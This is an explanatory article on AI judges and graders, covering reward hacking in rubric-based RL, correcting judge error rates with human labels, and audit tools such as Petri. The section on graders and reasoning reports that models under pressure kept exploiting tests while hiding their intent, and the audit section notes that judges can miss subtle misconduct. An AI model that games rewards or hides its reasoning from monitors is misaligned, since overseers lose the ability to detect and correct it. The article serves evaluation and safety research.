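Retraining the judge on the policy's latest responses addresses the problem that Pan and colleagues describe, because the judge is then trained on the kind of text it has to score. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this for proofs, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 train the judge along with the policy. Retraining works only if the new labels are better than the old judge's scores. A judge retrained on its own verdicts would repeat its mistakes with more confidence. Each retraining also changes how responses are scored, so a rising reward may reflect a more lenient judge rather than better responses. Shopee's frozen judge avoids that ambiguity but can't learn from new kinds of responses that the policy produces.

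Adding checkable rewards gives the policy some training signal that no judge can distort. Shopee scores code by the share of tests it passes, mathematics with an answer checker, and instructions about format or word counts with a program, so a policy can't earn these rewards by sounding good. However, checkable rewards in mathematics don't fix a biased reward for product descriptions, and the policy can learn to behave well on the first task and badly on the second. Mixing checkable rewards with a judge's scores helps most when a program can check part of the same response the judge scores, such as its length or the numbers it reports.

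Held-out judges reveal the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores the policy's responses with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using the training judge's prompts and rubrics, so any gap between the two scores must come from the judges. The panel's verdict on each criterion is the unanimous one. If that means a criterion counts only when all three judges accept it, the panel will be stricter from the start. For example, if each judge recognizes 90 per cent of met criteria and their errors are independent, all three will accept only about 73 per cent of them. Growth in the gap during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than the size of the gap.

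Compared with human graders in medicine and science, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the two possible verdicts. This is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tests. The researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth. A panel can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because every judge would apply the same faulty criterion. It also misses biases that all its members share with the training judge, and current models share several.

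A developer can still use such a panel to decide when to stop. In the medical run, stopping at step 240 would have avoided 360 steps of training and a loss of about three points of real quality. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from that model but didn't improve the quality it reached at a given distance. Checking the panel too often makes it less reliable, because a developer who picks the best of a hundred saved versions by the panel's score is optimizing against it.

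Human audits are the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, but they cover few responses. If 1 per cent of responses exploit a flaw, a person who reads 100 at random has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and must read about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Reading the responses on which the training judge and the panel disagree most should find flaws sooner, but a random sample is still needed to find flaws that fool both. Human readers can also miss errors in long technical work.

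None of these methods removes the judge's bias. The most defensible combination uses programs to check responses where possible, a judge trained on new human labels for the rest, and a panel and human readers whose judgments are never used in the reward.

### Why graders should not read the reasoning

OpenAI advises against having a judge score the policy's chain of thought, even though it might reveal a plan to cheat. The advice appears in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September 28, 2026 guidelines on the evidence developers should assemble before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach models to evade monitoring of that reasoning.

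OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that watching a model's reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. It also reports that researchers commonly worry that changes in training could destroy this advantage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how dependably a monitor that sees what a model thinks and does will notice its errors and dangerous conduct. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

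If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the policy can regain the reward by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The grader scores both the same, and the second may need a smaller change in behavior, especially if cheating still earns reward. Training could therefore stop the policy from mentioning its cheating without stopping the cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When training put strong pressure on a model's reasoning, the model kept exploiting its tests at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intent.

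A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts are not used as rewards. Deliberative alignment kept the reasoning out of the reward in 2024 by hiding the chain of thought from its judge during reinforcement learning. It is hard to keep a monitor's verdicts from influencing training at all. If developers discard every training run that sets off the monitor, they are selecting for reasoning that doesn't set it off, though far more weakly than a reward on every response would.

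When the reasoning is hidden, a grader will reward a right answer reached by a bad argument, which is the weakness that verdicts on every step were meant to correct. Developers can partly correct this by asking the policy to present its argument in the answer and grading that, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did with proofs. The private reasoning then remains useful for monitoring. How long it will stay candid is uncertain, because the same network writes both texts and habits learned in the answer may spread to the reasoning. OpenAI calls the guidelines early practices that it expects to revise.

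## How can a judge's errors be corrected in reported results?

Researchers often report the share of responses that a judge accepts as if it were the share that are correct. The two differ when the judge makes mistakes, and judging more responses doesn't remove the difference. But with human labels for some of the responses, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the reported share.

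### Why a raw pass rate is biased

Let p be the share of a model's responses that are correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct responses and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so

reported rate = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − q₀)

A typical judge in the study of feedback on student programs has a sensitivity of roughly 0.96 and a specificity of roughly 0.25. At those rates, if 60 per cent of a model's responses are correct, the reported rate is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87.6 per cent. If 50 per cent of another model's responses are correct, its reported rate is 85.5 per cent. The true gap of 10 points between the two models is therefore reported as 2.1 points.

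A judge can also make a model look worse than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reported rate is too high when p is below (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when p is above it. This threshold is 95 per cent for the lenient judge above, but about 18 per cent for a strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of answers to legal questions. Human raters in that study accepted 72.0 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, while the judge accepted 62.1 per cent, partly because it rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3 per cent of the answers, but this agreement rate does not reveal the 10-point bias.

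Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the first example it gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.60, the correct value. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate.

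Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies the sampling error by 4.8. With 1,000 judged responses, the reported 87.6 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2 points, while the corrected 60 per cent has a margin of almost 10 points. Even that margin is too small, because it is calculated as if q₁ and q₀ were known exactly.

### An interval that includes the judge's error rates

Researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, which is a set of responses with both human labels and verdicts from the judge. Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. Let r be the reported rate over n judged responses, and let the calibration set contain m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect responses. Then

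variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + p² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate. The full method also adds one success and one failure to the counts behind q₁ and q₀, so that a judge with no errors on ten examples isn't treated as perfect. It makes a similar adjustment to r, shifts the center slightly, and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

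For the lenient judge, with n = 1,000 and 100 human labels of each kind, the margin is about 22 points. More than half of the variance comes from the uncertainty in q₀. Judging more responses would reduce only the first of the three terms, so getting the margin below about 20 points would require more human labels.

The researchers tested the interval in simulations with a better judge (q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7), 1,000 responses and 200 human labels. It contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of p. They also estimated how often each of six older chatbots won in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two responses. The interval again worked as intended, but was 18 to 27 points wide.

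### How many labels, and of which kind

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide for the judge in their simulations when the reported rate is 30 per cent. But their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels in total and just under 10 for 200 of each kind. The example is also unusually favorable, because a reported rate of 30 per cent corresponds to a true rate of zero, where the method cuts off half of the interval. At a reported rate of 50 per cent, an interval less than 10 points wide takes almost 900 labels.

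Their advice on which responses to label starts with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect ones. The pilot gives rough values of q₁ and q₀, which determine how to divide the rest:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √( (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) )

If a judge with q₁ = 0.98 and q₀ = 0.90 accepts 89.2 per cent of responses, the rule assigns 157 of 200 labels to correct responses and 43 to incorrect ones. Most of the test responses are correct, so an error in q₁ matters more than an error in q₀.

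The rule assumes both rates are close to 1, so it fails for the lenient judge. It would assign that judge 124 correct and 76 incorrect responses, while minimizing the variance directly gives 81 and 119. With a poor judge, it is safer to put the pilot estimates into the variance formula and try several divisions. Nobody knows which responses are incorrect before labeling them, so if 7.5 per cent are incorrect, as in the student-program study, finding ten for the pilot takes about 133 labels on average.

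People could instead label a random sample of the model's responses and report that result without using a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate has lower variance than this judge-free estimate, given the same number of labels and unlimited judging. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses has to be right more than 85.4 per cent of the time to help. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time helps only if between 17 and 83 per cent of the responses are actually correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. Chatbot Arena is a hard test because each label is one user's vote. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

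### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labeled responses are a random sample from the model under test, the labels can also be used to estimate its pass rate directly. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels for both purposes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a general method for combining a small set of measurements with many machine predictions, with no assumptions about how the predictions are made.

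estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabeled responses − judge's pass rate on labeled responses)

Suppose people label 200 responses and accept 62 per cent of them. The judge accepts 70 per cent of the same responses and 68 per cent of 5,000 unlabeled responses. The judge is too lenient, but that doesn't matter here because it affects both of the judge's rates. The 2-point difference between those rates suggests that the labeled sample was slightly better than average. Subtracting the full difference from 62 per cent (λ = 1) gives an estimate of 60 per cent, and subtracting half of it (λ = 0.5) gives 61 per cent.

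The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge, and that a suitable λ makes its variance no higher than that of an estimate from human labels alone. If the verdicts don't correlate with the labels at all, the best λ is zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate.

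The table compares the methods for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other judged responses. The correction formula uses 100 labels of each kind, and prediction-powered inference uses the best λ. Margins are in percentage points.

| Judge's sensitivity / specificity | Raw pass rate | Margin, human labels alone | Margin, correction formula | Margin, prediction-powered inference |
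|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 / 0.25 | 87.6% | 6.8 | 21.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 / 0.70 | 66.0% | 6.8 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 59.0% | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Prediction-powered inference has the smallest margin in every row, but the lenient judge adds almost nothing to the human labels.

The correction formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled responses come from a different source than the responses being evaluated. Suppose the judge in the second row evaluates a model that is right 50 per cent of the time, using an old calibration set in which only 25 per cent of responses are correct. The judge accepts 60 per cent of the new responses and 45 per cent of the old ones. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives 25 + (60 − 45) = 40 per cent, while the correction formula gives the correct 50 per cent. The formula requires q₁ and q₀ to be the same in both sets,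 but the share of correct responses can differ. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason.

### The limit on savings

How many human labels can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number required. They first show that, when verdicts and labels are both yes or no, no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Even with unlimited judging, that method makes each human label worth at most

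1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor therefore at most 2, whenever

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true labels ≤ evaluated model's true score

The proof also assumes that people label a random sample of responses and that the estimator uses only verdicts and labels, without modeling how either depends on the question.

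Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The saving is small because the judge makes ten errors, as many as the failures it is supposed to count. If it catches all ten failures but also rejects ten correct answers, ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, each label is worth 1.25. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90 per cent of the time, but it saves no labels. A developer therefore can't work out from the agreement rate alone how many labels a judge will save.

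In experiments on MMLU and MT-bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, and with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B as well. These models are old, but the theorem still applies as models improve because it is about how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

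The condition fails when checking is easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference answer. If such a judge is right about 98 per cent of both correct and incorrect responses, and the model being evaluated is right 60 per cent of the time, each human label used with the judge gives as much precision as about 12 without it. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes ε times as many errors as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge with half as many errors as the model can therefore save up to three-quarters of the labels.

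### When error rates differ

A judge's error rates can be measured once and used to correct every model's results only if they are the same for every model. Suppose two models are both right 60 per cent of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for model A but 0.6 for model B, whose mistakes are more convincing. The judge then marks 66 per cent of A's responses and 70 per cent of B's as correct. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 60 and 66.7 per cent, which widens B's false lead from 4 points to 6.7.

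In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this with real models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
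| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction, further from the truth than the raw comparison. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The interval for the difference included zero, but sharing error rates still created a false lead for Qwen. A statistically insignificant difference in J therefore doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

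Prediction-powered inference, which used separate labels for each model, correctly identified which model was ahead in biology but overestimated its lead. A second judge gave a similar estimate of +13.7. J was so low that the judges had little influence on Gemma's estimate, so the labeled answers may have been an unlucky sample.

A judge's error rates can also differ between datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model judges to estimate what share of the images in part of a vision benchmark had wrong labels. When corrected with error rates from four other sets of images, the estimates ranged from 42 to 87 per cent. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48 per cent. Together, the judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels in that part of the benchmark but almost none of those in another dataset, ImageNet-A.

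If a known feature such as length causes the difference, researchers can correct short and long responses separately and then average the results, as Lee and colleagues propose. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to differ between groups of responses. But each group needs its own human labels. Scales with more than two grades also need more labels, because researchers have to estimate how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. With six grades, that means 30 rates instead of two.

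*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) avoids human labels by comparing several imperfect annotators. It assumes that their errors are independent given the true label and observed features such as difficulty. Without adjusting for such features, model judges' errors are often correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, nine judges carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Judges from different developers should be less correlated, but measuring how much less requires human labels.

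### A validation procedure

The following procedure combines the protocol of Norman and colleagues, the reporting checklist of Fiedler and the calibration method of Lee and colleagues.

1. Define a correct response in writing, and have two people label a few dozen examples. If they often disagree, revise the definition before testing any judge. Then fix the judge's version, prompt and settings.
2. Check the judge's repeatability, with stored responses switched off, and its position bias if it compares pairs. Norman and colleagues advise against calling a judge reliable if that bias is 0.10 or more. Changes to layout and wording, like those in the Judge Reliability Harness, can reveal other instabilities.
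3. Draw a random sample of each model's responses to the actual test, and have people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. Don't label only the responses that the judge rejected, because that makes its specificity look too high. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, a margin of 5 points takes about 370 labels without a judge and about 230 with the judge in the second row of the earlier table.
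4. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J separately for each model, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference in J between two models excludes zero, don't share error rates between them.
5. Use prediction-powered inference if each model has its own random sample of labels. Use the correction formula if the labels come from other data and there is good evidence that the error rates carry over. If J is close to zero, report the human labels alone.
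6. Publish the raw and corrected rates, the number of human labels, the judge's error rates, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in them. To compare two models, give both the same questions, and keep each question's two results together when calculating the interval.
7. Save the labeled responses and run the judge on them again at regular intervals, since providers sometimes change hosted models without notice. A new judge can use the same labels, but a new model or a new kind of question needs new ones.

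## Can a judge check work it could not produce?

As models improve, fewer people can tell whether a model's answers to the hardest questions are right. Developers therefore hope that a judge can recognize a good response that it couldn't have written. This works for puzzles with a quick, exact test, but much less well for questions that require knowledge the judge lacks.

### Where checking is easier

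Checking that 97 is a factor of 9,991 takes one division, while finding that factor by trying the primes in order takes 25. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, the search becomes impractical but the check stays easy. A failed software test is also easy to confirm by running the program on the same input again. A passed test proves less, since the program may still fail on other inputs.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can become a producer by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference between checking and producing is therefore the computation needed for the search. Whether a fast method can always replace the search is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science. For work such as fiction, the checker judges quality only approximately, so using it to choose among candidates raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a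 good result.

An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that a model can learn to check without learning to produce. The task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. With ten points there are up to 181,440 such routes, but checking one means looking up only ten connections. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of valid and invalid routes. After training, the model's log-ratio score, the one that DPO produces, separated valid from invalid routes at least as well as a scalar reward model did. The model still did not learn to find valid routes itself.

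Producing can also be the easier task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that this happens when many answers are correct, because a producer needs only one of them while a checker has to handle every borderline case. Its example is a pair of networks that differ in structure. Drawing such a pair is trivial, but deciding whether two given networks differ or are the same one with its points relabeled can be difficult. (The paper calls this decision NP-hard, which nobody has proved.)

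It is less clear whether a judge can check a long proof it could not produce. According to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a producer has to find a whole chain of deductions that fits together, while a checker only has to confirm that the chain is valid. But small errors add up over a long chain. A judge that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound steps will reject a sound proof of 200 steps 87 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. A judge can check a forecast's reasoning and sources, but nobody can check its conclusion until the outcome is known.

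For plain facts, the advantage of checking over recalling depends on the model's exposure to them in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they could recognize some facts they couldn't recall, but only within a certain range of exposure. That may explain why an earlier study found no such advantage on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The models had probably seen many of those facts often enough to recall them.

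*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more direct evidence from difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, with human experts supplying the correct labels. On most problems, a model labeled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The paper takes this as a sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the models they check. However, this is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would label exactly as many steps correctly as the model had written correctly. The result shows only that these judges did better than accepting everything.

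### What happens when the judge doesn't know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or unsure, counting any response with a mistake as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14 per cent of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

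Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had to pick the correct response from a pair, using no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or the human answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: human answer | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: human answer |
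|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, agreement was far lower on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. A human reference restored most of that agreement, so the main problem was that the judges didn't know the answer, not that these questions were harder to grade. Giving a judge its own answer helped when that answer was right, but a wrong answer never helped and usually lowered agreement slightly. Judges also accepted more incorrect responses from themselves than from other models, especially when they used their own answer as the reference or had no reference.

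Judges can do worse with a wrong reference than with none. The researchers edited the human answers to reach false conclusions while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the false one. The judges mostly followed the false reference and rejected correct responses. When a judge did accept a response, it had sometimes identified the mistake and overruled the reference, but more often it had wrongly labeled the response as matching the reference.

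False references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that MT-bench supplies for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40. Experts can check a model's references instead of writing every one themselves. References from GPT-4o that experts had checked gave an agreement of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for human-written ones. Checking is a sensible use of an expert's time, because an answer checked once can be used to grade hundreds of responses.

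The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models can answer many more of its questions. The difficulty now arises on harder questions, at the edge of what current models can do, where developers most need judges. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on label savings that also applies there, where the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

### Code critics

A judge can also help a person check work instead of giving the verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reads a request and an answer, quotes suspicious passages and explains what is wrong with them.

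To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and its scores became the reward for reinforcement learning. Training on unaltered code alone worked much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques were good.

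CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT made on its own, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

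The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. OpenAI generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each passage quoted. It could adjust the balance by changing the bonus, since a larger one produced longer, more thorough critiques with more false alarms.

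Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. The contractor started from the model's comments, often deleted some and occasionally added others. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques written by people working alone. Teams did better because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. But since contractors seldom added comments, the team would often miss a bug that the critic had missed.

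OpenAI then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent got a similarly low rating. The comparison favours the critic, because the first group contained only answers in which it had reported a problem, and the reviewers had read its critiques. The study also didn't test whether a model trained on the corrected ratings would write better code.

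Later systems, such as DeepSeekMath-V2 with its meta-verifier and OSVerify with its validator, have automated the contractors' role of rejecting false alarms.

### Errors that models share

If a judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it assesses, it will miss the errors that matter most. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected from their accuracy. An older measure, error consistency, does this but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The new one, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates observed and chance agreement from the probability each model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question:

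observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The formula for chance agreement assumes that every question has the same number of options.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on the option they choose. Both are right on 70 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 10 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, observed agreement is 0.80 and CAPA is 0.42. If they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13. Error consistency is 0.38 in both cases.

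Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without reference answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. The self-preference described earlier may therefore be an extreme case of a wider preference for similar models, and choosing a judge from another developer may not avoid it. The study shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

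The overlap also affects training. In weak-to-strong generalization, a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels and ends up more accurate than the smaller one. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1 |
| Small supervisor, already trained on the task | 79.2 |
| Large model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5 |
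| Large model trained on correct labels | 86.3 |

The large model gained more on tasks where its mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The model trained by the supervisor correctly answered 42.2 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong. This is encouraging for supervision by smaller models, but the supervisors here were initially more accurate than their students, and a supervisor of a much more capable model would not be.

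The same study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity. The data come from models available by early 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

Shared errors limit how many faults a panel of judges can catch. Suppose each of three judges misses 20 per cent of serious faults. If the misses are independent, all three judges miss only 0.8 per cent. But if half of each judge's misses are faults that no judge can detect, and the rest are independent, the panel misses 10.1 per cent, and a panel of thirty would still miss 10 per cent.

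### Judges in alignment audits

Developers also use judges to look for harmful tendencies in a model, such as deceiving users or disabling oversight. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for these alignment audits. A researcher describes a scenario, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the software tools, and a judge scores the record of the tested model's behavior from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities. The records often run to tens of thousands of tokens, so people can't read hundreds of them for every model.

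The judge first extracts quotations from the record and then bases its assessment on them, which made it much less likely to invent details. Anthropic also found that judges sometimes violated the rubric's instructions by scoring a record as misaligned merely because it contained something odd. Adding qualities such as "disappointing behavior" gave judges another place to note these concerns and seemed to reduce the problem.

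In its pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 scenarios, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. When a judge scored the same record twice, the two scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, a possible sign of bias towards its own family. The smaller o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s and underrated worrying records. The developers say their judge may miss subtle misconduct and flag harmless behavior. They also say its scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and that users should read a representative sample of records themselves.

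These scores now support public claims about new models. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models sabotage AI research. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic calls it the company's "most aligned model to date" on this audit. Another of its system cards combines the audit with reports from pilot use, a review of training data and Claude's own review of the assessment, which is the least independent of these checks. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool doesn't depend on any AI developer. The current version,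 Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 scenarios. The judge's errors can still be correlated with the target's, regardless of who owns the tool.

Where developers report human checks of such scores, the results have been favorable. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that the results of *Bloom*, a related tool that measures one chosen behavior at a time, correlate strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave. Both findings depend mostly on cases that are fairly easy to see. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records contain blatant misconduct and 10 contain subtle misconduct, and a judge flags all the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.91 with the truth, even though it missed every case of the kind a careful deceiver would produce.

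### Can more checking keep a judge ahead?

Some researchers expect trained verifiers to stay ahead of the models they check by using more computation. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this by checking new proofs repeatedly in order to label them. Mathematicians' grades of its competition proofs suggest that the method still tracked whether proofs were correct.

The opposing view is that a judge has the same blind spots as the model it oversees, particularly when both come from the same developer or were trained on similar data. Repeated checks then confirm the same mistake, and training on the judge's scores makes the mistake more common.

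Whether extra checks help depends on why the judge misses a fault. They help when the judge overlooked something it could have noticed. This often happens in mathematics and code, where a critic can point to the faulty line. They don't help when the judge lacks a fact or shares a misconception, which is the more likely cause in the finance questions and perhaps in subtle misconduct. A developer can find out by having experts label a sample of responses and measuring what share of the faulty ones still pass as the number of checks rises. If that share levels off well above zero, the developer needs a reference answer, a test that a program can run, or a human expert.
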